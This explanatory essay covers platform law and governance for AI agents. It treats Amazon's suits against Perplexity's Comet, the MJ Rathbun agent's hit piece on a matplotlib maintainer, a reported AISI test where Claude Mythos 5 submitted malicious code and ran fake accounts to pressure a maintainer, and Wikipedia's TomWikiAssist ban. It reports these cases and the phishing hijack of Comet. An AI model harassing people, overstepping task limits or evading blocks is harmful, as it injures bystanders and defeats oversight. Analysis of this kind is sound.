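Amazon mainly demanded transparency. If Amazon can't tell an agent from a customer, it can't monitor the agent, restrict it or raise problems with its developer. Kaba also complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery method and didn't let customers add items to an existing delivery. An Amazon spokesperson later argued that shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

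On security, Kaba wrote that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. He cited reports that one click on a malicious link could make Comet steal user data, and that Comet would open an obvious phishing email, visit the fake site and ask its user for bank login details. An agent logged in to a shopping account can spend its user's money, so security is a reasonable concern whatever Amazon's other motives are.

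Perplexity answered in a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation". It argued that software had been a tool for 50 years, "like a wrench in the hands of the user", but was now also becoming labour, "an assistant, an employee, an agent" (TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*). On this view, customers may send an agent to shop for them, and the agent has the same rights they do. Perplexity also said that login details stay on the user's device and never reach its servers. It accused Amazon of caring more about showing people ads than about making shopping easier (Insurance Journal, 2025).

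Amazon has a commercial interest in keeping out other companies' shopping agents. It was developing its own, and ads are less useful when an agent does the shopping. Perplexity therefore had a reason not to identify Comet, since Amazon would probably have blocked it. Signed identification is harder to forge, but it would run into the same problem on any platform that doesn't want agents at all.

### Three legal tools

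Breach of contract is the simplest claim. A platform can sue a user who breaks its terms of service without proving that the user meant to, but it normally has to show how much it lost as a result. The contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a platform may need a related claim against a company that only supplies the software. One such claim is tortious interference, which means deliberately getting someone else to break a contract.

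The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is an anti-hacking law from the 1980s. It forbids obtaining information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. It covers practically any computer on the internet. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a victim can sue if the violation caused a loss of at least $5,000.

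Section 502 of the California Penal Code is the state's counterpart to the CFAA. It forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing someone else to, and it has no $5,000 minimum for a civil claim. Amazon's 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity relied on both laws. They pose a greater threat than a contract claim, and Amazon could use them without showing that Perplexity had agreed to any terms.

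### Whose permission counts

Neither law defines authorisation very clearly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to enter that part of the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close the gate, or whether a contract or policy can too.

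In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this to a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn had sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. In a preliminary ruling, the court found that pages open to everybody probably have no gate, so visiting them isn't "without authorization" even after such a letter. But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

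An Amazon customer's account does have a gate, because it needs a password. The customer is willing to let the agent in, but Amazon isn't. The Ninth Circuit faced a similar conflict in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures used people's Facebook logins, with their consent, to combine their social media accounts. Facebook had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its connections. The judges compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and enters the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw him out, so he needs permission from the bank as well as from his friend.

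A platform's rule against agents would be only a matter of contract if the user's permission were enough. But if an agent also needs the platform's permission, a company can send a letter that turns its preference about agents into something close to a criminal prohibition.

### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She did so because she thought Amazon was likely to win, although she found the question close. Comet entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. She gave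 Perplexity a week to seek help from the Ninth Circuit, which paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on 11 June and threw out the injunction on 4 August. They applied *Van Buren*, under which access means entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers exchange messages with the Assistant but never contact Amazon's servers, so Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's system directly. The judges also decided that Perplexity hadn't used the Assistant to enter, because on these facts the user was the one entering, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant itself couldn't violate the CFAA, because the law applies to people and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The claim under section 502 failed for the same reason.

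So Perplexity won in court with the wrench, and not with its public argument that software had become an employee.

The judges also relied on the rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity, which they thought Congress was unlikely to have intended (Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*). Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

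The judges found that Perplexity didn't access Amazon's computers, so they didn't need to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed its customers' permission. *Power Ventures* therefore still stands. The judges also limited the ruling to the evidence before them. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that an agent that has more autonomy or communicates more directly with a website's servers might still create liability. A company that runs the agent's browser on its own servers would be in a weaker position than Perplexity.

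### Amazon's turn to contract law

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September. The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. According to Constantin, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers do. The ruling depended heavily on what those servers do, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it.

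The Ninth Circuit left room for a contract claim, writing in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. Amazon might likewise beat Perplexity on grounds other than hacking. Goldman thinks the law could reasonably back Amazon, which had made its wishes clear. But he worries that if courts enforce every site's conditions, people could incur serious liability by accident unless they read the terms of every service they visit.

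Amazon has also gone back to technical blocking. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a popup about an unauthorised AI agent and the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed" (Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon was able to block Muse even though it says the assistant doesn't identify itself while browsing. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

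### A person who runs their own agent

Suppose someone in Oakland has an OpenClaw agent that shops through her own Amazon account. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, she is the one accessing Amazon's computers and the agent is her tool, so the argument that cleared Perplexity does not help her. She has to argue that she has permission, and the strength of that argument depends on what the agent does and what Amazon has told her.

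| What the operator does | Anti-hacking law | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agent read pages open to everybody, after a letter telling her to stop | Probably lawful under *hiQ* | Breach only if she agreed to the terms |
| Lets the agent use her own account against the platform's rules, with no letter | Probably lawful, since *Power Ventures* requires more than a breach of terms | Breach |
| Continues after a letter that forbids the agent but leaves her account open | Unsettled | Breach, and plainly deliberate |
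| Opens a new account after the platform has banned her personally | The platform's strongest case, under *Power Ventures* | Breach if she accepted terms that forbid it |

A cease-and-desist letter therefore doesn't make further access unlawful on its own. It proves that the platform has withdrawn its permission and that the recipient knows this, which matters only if the access required permission. Amazon's popup might serve the same purpose, and it reaches the customer while the agent is shopping.

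The hardest case is a letter that forbids only the agent. Amazon would cite *Power Ventures*, where continuing after a letter and a block was enough for liability. The operator could reply that Power was an outsider, whereas she is the account holder and Amazon still lets her shop by hand. Under *Van Buren*, she is allowed into the account, and a rule about which tool she uses looks more like the rule about purpose that the police sergeant broke without violating the statute. The Ninth Circuit's concern for ordinary users also helps her. She would probably win in that court, but the judges limited their remarks to Comet's users, and nobody has tested the argument with an agent that runs unattended.

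The CFAA is also hard to apply to unattended agents, because it covers only intentional access. A user who asks Comet to buy toilet paper from Amazon intends to access Amazon. But if an OpenClaw agent logs in on its own to a site its operator never mentioned, the platform would have trouble proving that the operator intended the access. California's BOT Act has the same weakness. A contract claim avoids this problem, because an operator who agreed to keep automated tools off her account has broken that agreement whether or not she knew what the agent was doing.

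### What a platform could prove and collect

Platforms usually count the cost of investigating and blocking an agent as their loss. Kaba cited a 2022 ruling that allowed Facebook to claim investigative costs under the CFAA. Amazon estimated that it had spent more than $5,000 on blocking Comet (*US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026)), a small sum for a product with so many users. At an assumed $100 an hour, staff would have to spend 50 hours on one person's agent to reach $5,000.

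Even large companies have struggled to enforce their terms of service in court. Ryanair sued the owner of Booking.com for accessing the airline's ticketing portal through intermediaries, and the court accepted that a company can be liable for directing someone else's unauthorised access, as IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* describes. A jury found for Ryanair, but in January 2025 the trial judge overturned the verdict because the airline hadn't proved a loss of $5,000. Facebook won about $80,000 in damages from Power Ventures, but only after more than eight years of litigation.

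A platform can sue for breach of contract however small its loss, but it may recover very little. When the Oakland agent buys toilet paper, Amazon makes a sale. Amazon could argue that the agent's user would have seen ads and bought other things if she had shopped in person, but it would have trouble putting a figure on that loss for one customer. On a forum such as Reddit, volunteer moderators do much of the cleanup and readers bear most of the annoyance, and neither appears as a loss in the platform's accounts. An injunction would often be worth more to a platform than damages, because an operator who ignores one risks punishment for contempt of court.

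### Why platforms sue companies

Perplexity was easy to sue because it has an office, a named chief executive and enough money to pay a judgment. A single order would have changed Comet for all of its users. Reddit's legal demands over the Zurich experiment also went to an institution, a university. An order against one hobbyist stops only one agent, and a platform facing a thousand hobbyists would have to prove the facts of each case separately.

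No intermediary makes a good substitute defendant. The OpenClaw Foundation is even further from "accessing" a website than Perplexity was, and an order against it wouldn't stop the copies people have already installed. The model provider sends instructions to the agent much as Perplexity's servers did, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would probably protect it too.

A platform must also find the operator. In US courts, it can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand records from an email company or internet provider, but that takes months and may not produce a name. Amazon is unusual because it ships to its customers' homes and charges their bank cards, so it could identify the person in Oakland in seconds.

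Suing people who use shopping agents is difficult for Amazon because they are its customers. Techdirt suggests that the likely public backlash may be the only thing stopping a company like Amazon from going after users, and compares the idea to the recording industry's years of suing music fans. It adds that a demand letter can work without a lawsuit. Most people who get a letter from Amazon's lawyers about a minor purchase will presumably turn the agent off, even if the legal claim is weak, but a letter won't work against an operator nobody can find.

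### What a ban costs the operator

Closing a customer's account is much cheaper for the platform than suing, because it requires no judge or proof of loss. According to IAPP, Amazon apparently suspended customers' accounts at first, then reversed course. IAPP thinks that acting against users may be the more legally appropriate remedy, because people are generally responsible for what their agents do.

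A ban hurts most when the agent uses its operator's own account. An Amazon customer could lose a Prime membership, years of order history and perhaps their e-books, and Amazon would easily recognise a new account with the same card and delivery address. Someone who sells on Amazon could lose income. The platform also loses a paying customer with each ban, which may be why Amazon backed down.

An agent that argues about films on a forum normally has its own account, so if the forum bans it, the operator loses little more than the account's followers and reputation score. The operator still has the agent's character file, memory and instructions on their computer and can use them with a new account.

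## The matplotlib agent on GitHub: project rules and a hidden operator

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent with its own accounts published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The agent identified itself as a bot, but neither readers nor the volunteer knew who was running it.

The agent worked on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and develop it together. Anyone can suggest a change to an open-source project there by opening a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Matplotlib, the project in this case, is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, described what happened in a series of four posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. According to their opening, which the blog jmason.ie (2026) reproduces, matplotlib is downloaded about 130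 million times a month.

### The refusal and the attack

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun, apparently after Mary J. Rathbun, an American zoologist who studied crustaceans. Its pull request replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three files. According to the agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), this cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

Shambaugh had written up this task and marked it as a good first issue for new programmers. He had spent longer describing and measuring the problem than fixing it would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from the work. He closed the pull request with a note that the issue was for human contributors.

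The agent then used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's past work, and found at least seven performance improvements of his that the project had merged. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy, since matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, and of acting out of ego and insecurity. It published the post on GitHub Pages, GitHub's web hosting service, and linked to it from the closed pull request with the line "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib", which Willison (2026) quotes. By the log's account, all this took two hours. (The log is decent evidence of what the agent did, because the post and comments were public. It is poor evidence of why, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for anything it has just done.)

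Shambaugh replied on the pull request that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would wait to see how this first case developed. The agent published an apology, left the attack online, and kept sending code to other projects.

The agent was right that nobody had reviewed the code before closing the request. When the maintainers did discuss the change, they decided the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone.

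About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post directly. This is only his impression, and he was the post's target, but it suggests that the attack persuaded a fair number of strangers. He was unusually well prepared to answer it because he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had time to spend hours that same day drafting his own account.

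### What the operator said

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published much of the operator's statement, which described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the operator's personal files. The operator told it to find and fix bugs in science projects and to schedule its own jobs for checking messages and finding more projects.

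The operator also told the agent to blog often, which saved the operator from reading progress reports. When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and let it keep running.

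The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain the six days in the statement.

The operator also published the agent's character file, SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. The section titled "The Only Real Rule" barred the agent from being an asshole or leaking private material, and ended with "Everything else is fair game." The file had no equivalent of the line in OpenClaw's current template about checking before taking public actions that nobody asked for.

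Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no jailbreak, meaning a prompt designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and no instruction to harm anyone. He thinks the attack followed easily from the character the file described. That seems plausible, but one incident can't show it, because nobody knows how many agents with equally pushy files have had code refused and moved on.

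### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

The GitHub record makes the last possibility hard to believe. Shambaugh used a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, and found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into that period. A person could hardly have kept up that activity, or researched and written posts of that length so quickly.

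Shambaugh also takes the record as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but it is weaker evidence for that. An agent on a schedule will work through the night no matter who thought of the attack, and the operator could have sent it a message in the seventh hour. The speed of the writing and the invented details show that a model produced the text, but don't rule out that someone asked for it.

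More helpful evidence is that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator were using it to cause trouble. But the operator is anonymous, has an obvious reason to play down their part, and could have made up the whole statement. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story took off, which could suggest a profit motive, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well make such an attack on its own, but that an operator could just as easily prompt one to do it. Shambaugh's estimate of 75% seems reasonable, though there isn't much to support a figure that exact.

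Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who wrote its character file. The agent could edit the file, and it had spent time on Moltbook early on. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment", a mistake that a person is much more likely to make than a current language model. Shambaugh had asked for a full edit history, which might settle the matter, but the operator supplied only a finished file.

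Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters whether the operator ordered the attack, since either an agent attacked someone unprompted or anyone can now order such an attack with little effort. That is about right for the person attacked, but the distinction matters more in court, where the operator's liability may depend on what they knew.

### Matplotlib's rule

Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for any new code, and that person must be able to show they understand the changes. Its contributor guide also forbids automated posting of AI output, to save reviewers' time (Hoodline (2026)). The rule worked as intended, since the code stayed out and closing the request took Shambaugh very little effort.

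The rule was easy to enforce because the agent had identified itself. If the account had posed as a nervous student, Shambaugh would have had to test whether its owner understood the code, perhaps by asking questions. But a model that can write a change can usually explain it too, so he would have had to rely on a hunch. If he had wrongly rejected a real student, he would have driven away the kind of beginner he had written the issue for.

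The rule also applies only inside the project. Matplotlib's maintainers could ban the account from their pages, but they could not control its blog or protect the person who enforced the rule. Maintainers generally review code under their real names, so an agent can search years of their work for something to use against them, while its operator's reputation is not at risk.

### GitHub's rules for machine accounts

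GitHub's Terms of Service don't let bots register accounts, but they allow "machine accounts", which a person sets up to perform automated tasks. That person accepts the terms on the account's behalf, provides a valid email address and is responsible for what the account does. Each person may have one free machine account besides their personal one.

GitHub's terms already made MJ Rathbun's owner responsible for the agent. Shambaugh agreed in his reply, writing that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. But the terms don't require owners to publish their names or prove them to GitHub. An email address was enough, and the operator had given the agent its own accounts.

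GitHub could have cut the agent off. It hosted the pull request, the comments and the blog, and its acceptable use policies forbid harassment. But deleting the account would also have destroyed most of the evidence, including the activity data that Shambaugh used for his timeline. He asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The account then went quiet, probably because the operator did so.

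### What the model providers could see

The operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company had the full picture. Switching makes it hard to detect a pattern over weeks, but it may have made less difference on the night of the attack. Each request includes the agent's recent context, so unless the operator changed models halfway through, one provider probably received the refusal, the search through Shambaugh's history, the draft and the command to publish it.

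Recognising this as an attack would have been harder, because coding agents routinely look up contributors and publish web pages, and harsh criticism of a named person is usually lawful. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a piece when asked through their websites. One of his readers objected that people would ask for an emotional argument against discrimination, not a hit piece. This is a good objection, because the agent's post was framed in much the same way.

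Shambaugh also reports that chatbots often stopped when he asked them to research his case, which he took as self-regulation by the big AI companies. Two readers offered a more mundane explanation. Across the agent's GitHub pages, people had pasted a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue, so a chatbot that visited those pages would stop regardless of the story's content.

Providers may be more useful for identifying an operator than for spotting the attack, because they normally have a payment record. But Shambaugh would first have had to find out which companies to ask.

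### A labelled agent with an unknown owner

Disclosure worked in the limited sense that the agent told people it was an AI. This met the standard in California's BOT Act, although the Act would not have applied because the agent wasn't trying to influence a sale or a vote. It would probably also have satisfied AB 410, a broader bill that failed.

The label did help Shambaugh, because knowing that software had written the post meant he didn't have to worry that an obsessive stranger might come after him in person. But it didn't identify anyone he could complain to, and neither did the agent. In a later comment, the agent mentioned guidance from an operator, but it also said that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

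Shambaugh contrasts this with what happened at the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using quotations from him that AI had made up. Within days the site withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication, and the reporter apologised under his own name. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew whom to blame. Nobody knew who operated MJ Rathbun, so the operator faced no such pressure.

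Shambaugh invited the agent's operator to contact him, anonymously if they liked, and to prove they ran it by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test shows only that someone controls the account. He later found clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

He has called for rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, make operators liable, and require platforms to enforce both. His own restraint suggests a milder version, in which a platform would keep the operator's name on file and release it only under a court order. That would still burden people with good reasons for anonymity, such as whistleblowers, but much less than showing their names beside every comment.

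### Defamation and AB 316

Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, but a court might disagree about much of it. In US law, defamation is broadly a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to others, that harms the person's reputation. The speaker must also have been at fault to some degree. Opinions don't count unless they imply false facts. Calling a maintainer insecure or prejudiced is probably an opinion, especially when the post describes the incident behind it. But according to Hoodline, Shambaugh also said the post contained hallucinated details, meaning falsehoods the model had made up. Those would be the best basis for a claim, provided they were damaging and readers took them as fact.

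The label might even help the operator on that last point. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over a false story ChatGPT produced about him, partly because a reasonable reader who saw the chatbot's warnings wouldn't have taken the story as fact. An operator could argue that everyone knew MJ Rathbun was software. The argument would be weaker here, since the post was presented as based on research and was published to the general public.

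The required degree of fault depends on who is suing. A private person normally has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth, which would be very difficult against an operator who never read the post. A volunteer maintainer is probably a private person, although a court might treat one as a public figure within a controversy over AI contributions. Negligence looks much easier to prove, because the operator told the agent to blog often and respond without asking, and didn't check what it published.

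Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences and present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether somebody else was partly to blame. The law doesn't create a new kind of claim, so a person suing for defamation must still prove every element, including fault.

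Suppose one operator tells an agent only to fix bugs, but the agent sets up a blog on its own and libels someone. Another operator's agent also libels someone, but that operator gave it a blog, told it not to back down and never reviewed its posts. AB 316 prevents both operators from blaming the agent's autonomy. The first can still argue, with some force, that nobody would have expected the libel. The second will struggle to argue this, and MJ Rathbun's operator seems to closely resemble the second. Operators who set up an agent as the second did now have even less excuse, because the matplotlib case was widely reported.

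The operator also left the post up after learning about the reaction. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeals court held that a tavern's owners could be liable for a defamatory message on the washroom wall if they knew about it and didn't remove it within a reasonable time. A plaintiff could make the same argument about a blog that the operator could edit.

All this assumes that California law applies, which would depend partly on where the people involved live, and that the plaintiff can find the operator. Suing GitHub instead would probably fail, because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A plaintiff could bring a John Doe suit to get GitHub's records, but California courts require evidence supporting the libel claim before they will unmask an anonymous speaker, so the plaintiff has to make much of the case without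 knowing who the defendant is. The plaintiff also normally has only a year from publication to sue. Most people in Shambaugh's position would reasonably settle for writing a reply.

### Changes on GitHub and in open-source projects

Open-source maintainers were tightening their rules before the attack, mainly because AI tools had made it easy to send them poor code. On 13 February 2026, two days after the attack, GitHub gave projects settings to turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. GitHub had been discussing the idea since January, so the timing is probably a coincidence. The settings keep out all strangers, so they work without detecting or identifying anybody, but they also exclude beginners, whom matplotlib was trying to attract.

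Other projects have continued to accept AI-written code but tried to make a person answer for each change. In January 2026, LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, adopted a policy much like matplotlib's. Contributors must review AI-written code themselves before asking anyone else to, agents may not act in the project's spaces without human approval, and nobody may use AI on good first issues. Like matplotlib's rule, the policy relies heavily on contributors' honesty.

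The Linux kernel's guidance also requires a human to sign every contribution, certifying the right to submit the code and taking responsibility for it. An AI agent may not add this signature, and the kernel doesn't accept anonymous contributions. This rule comes closest to providing what the matplotlib case lacked, a named person responsible for the contribution, though a determined operator could still invent a plausible name.

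Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, took another approach in February 2026 with a system called Vouch. A newcomer can't contribute until somebody the project trusts has vouched for them, and projects can share their lists of people they trust or have rejected. This makes a new account nearly useless, so an operator can't easily replace a banned one, and it doesn't reveal anyone's legal name. The weak point is the people who vouch, because an agent could flatter them, wear them down or impersonate them.

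A model tried something similar in July 2026, in a laboratory test rather than a private deployment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer spotted the code and refused it (Pinsent Masons), and GitHub disabled the accounts (tbreak). The institute knows of no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in simulations for *Alignment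 Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in versions where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They found similar results with other companies' models. MJ Rathbun argued with Shambaugh under a single name and said that it was an agent. When several fake accounts praise the same pull request, the maintainer has no such disclosure to go by and has to judge the code.

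## Wikipedia: approval before a bot may run

Matplotlib's maintainers turned MJ Rathbun away after it had sent them code, whereas the English-language Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit, expects a bot's operator to get permission before the bot starts work. Volunteer editors wrote and enforce this rule. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, leaves editorial policy to them.

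Wikipedia's bot policy holds bots to a high standard because they can edit much faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption. It quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence: people who drive without one can get into trouble even if they drive well, and having one doesn't entitle them to speed.

### How a bot gets its licence

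The applicant should be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of work the bot will do. They create a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, and its user page must prominently identify the operator's own account. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does and has to repair any damage. They don't have to give a legal name. Other editors can judge their competence better from their account's public record of past edits, and the operator has a reputation on that account to protect.

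The operator then files a public request, stating precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run, and where other editors agreed that the task was worth doing. Anyone may comment. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with technical skills whom the community has chosen, usually allows a short trial, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task, and an editor with the power to grant special rights adds a "bot" flag to the account.

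The bot flag lifts some of the software's limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so people who watch that list can focus on edits by other accounts. Roughly 300 accounts have held the flag in recent years.

Approval covers only the stated task, and a completely new task usually needs another request. Bots shouldn't make more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. Any administrator, a volunteer who can block accounts and delete pages, may immediately block an unapproved bot. Administrators may also block an approved bot that strays from its task, and its operator may face sanctions.

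Some editors have objected to the power this gives a small group. In May 2007, an editor called Durin proposed deleting the group's page because the group had built "a rather massive bureaucracy for itself", according to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper. The group survived and tried letting anyone with relevant experience join. The experiment ended the following February, after a self-nominated member rushed through a bot that didn't follow the rules.

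### ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG has been undoing vandalism since 2010. It learned from a large set of edits that people had labeled as vandalism or good, and it scores each new edit. If the score is above a threshold, the bot reverts the edit, restoring the previous version of the page.

Wikipedia normally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context. They may not even correct spelling, because a program can't allow for every exception. The community can exempt a bot that reverts vandalism if editors accept its rate of false positives.

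ClueBot NG's operators set the threshold so that the bot wrongly reverts at most 0.1% of good edits. By their figures, it catches about 40% of vandalism at this setting. It caught about 55% when the limit was 0.25%, so the operators lowered the limit on wrongful reverts by 60% and accepted that the bot would catch over a quarter less vandalism. This tradeoff makes sense on a site where most edits are good.

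Each revert comes with a link for reporting a false positive, and people review the reports. The bot generally doesn't revert the same person on the same page twice in a day, so someone with a genuine edit can put it back.

*Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*, a 2010 page from Wikipedia's bot requests for approval, shows editors catching errors during the trial. On 22 November an editor reported that the bot had restored vandalism somebody had just removed, and guessed that the two edits had collided. Three minutes later Crispy1989, who worked on the bot, replied that it was an ordinary false positive. He explained that the bot had mistaken the removal for vandalism because its training data contained few or no examples of people removing vandalism. He expected such errors to become less common as the data grew.

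### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several new ones, including one on Long Bets, a site for wagers about the distant future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, calls that article a competent summary that could pass a casual review. But volunteers read every new article on Wikipedia, and on 6 March they flagged the account because the writing looked AI-generated.

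ForkLog credits the editor SecretSpectre with noticing the account first. When SecretSpectre contacted it, the account promptly admitted to being an AI agent built with OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked it as an unapproved bot.

The agent's operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial company Covexent. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), he said important things were missing from Wikipedia and he thought the agent "could probably do a decent job of adding it". He had told it to edit Wikipedia, and it picked the articles and made the changes without asking him. Jacobs called the ban an overreaction and objected to editors' attempts to find out who was running the agent.

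On its blog, the agent called the block "Fair" because it hadn't applied for approval, but complained at length about how editors had questioned it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a passage in which the agent wrote of its articles, "I chose them". The agent also claimed to have been editing for weeks, but according to The Wikipedian's dates, it had been editing for less than a week when editors flagged it.

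Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so its indignation is poor evidence that it acted on its own. *Critical Point of View*, a collection edited by Geert Lovink and Nathaniel Tkacz, describes an earlier case in which an operator called Tawker nominated his bot in a Wikipedia election. When other editors removed the nomination, the bot protested, "Bots are editors too!" Everybody understood that Tawker was joking through his bot, but editors had no way to tell how much of what TomWikiAssist wrote came from Jacobs.

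Editors also tried to stop the agent directly by posting the string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue, as people had done on MJ Rathbun's pages. This worked at first. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked what the agent was for, and it replied on its talk page, where blocked users can usually still write. Another editor posted the string again, but this time the agent responded with a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and of calling it a "clanker". It then lost access to its talk page too. The editor searched the agent's public code on GitHub and found signs that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

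The bot policy tells operators not to answer questions about a bot through the bot's own account. TomWikiAssist answered such questions from its own account and gave a full name for its operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity, but nobody could say who had broken the rule or, at that point, whether the name was right.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It made AI-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and used residential proxies, which hide the origin of traffic by routing it through ordinary home connections. This one went quiet without ever explaining itself, and an administrator blocked it.

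### The ban on AI-written text

The next day, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline, proposed by Lebleu, that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support for it in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The previous guideline banned only articles that AI had written from scratch, so it covered TomWikiAssist's new articles but not its changes to existing ones. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and to help with translation.

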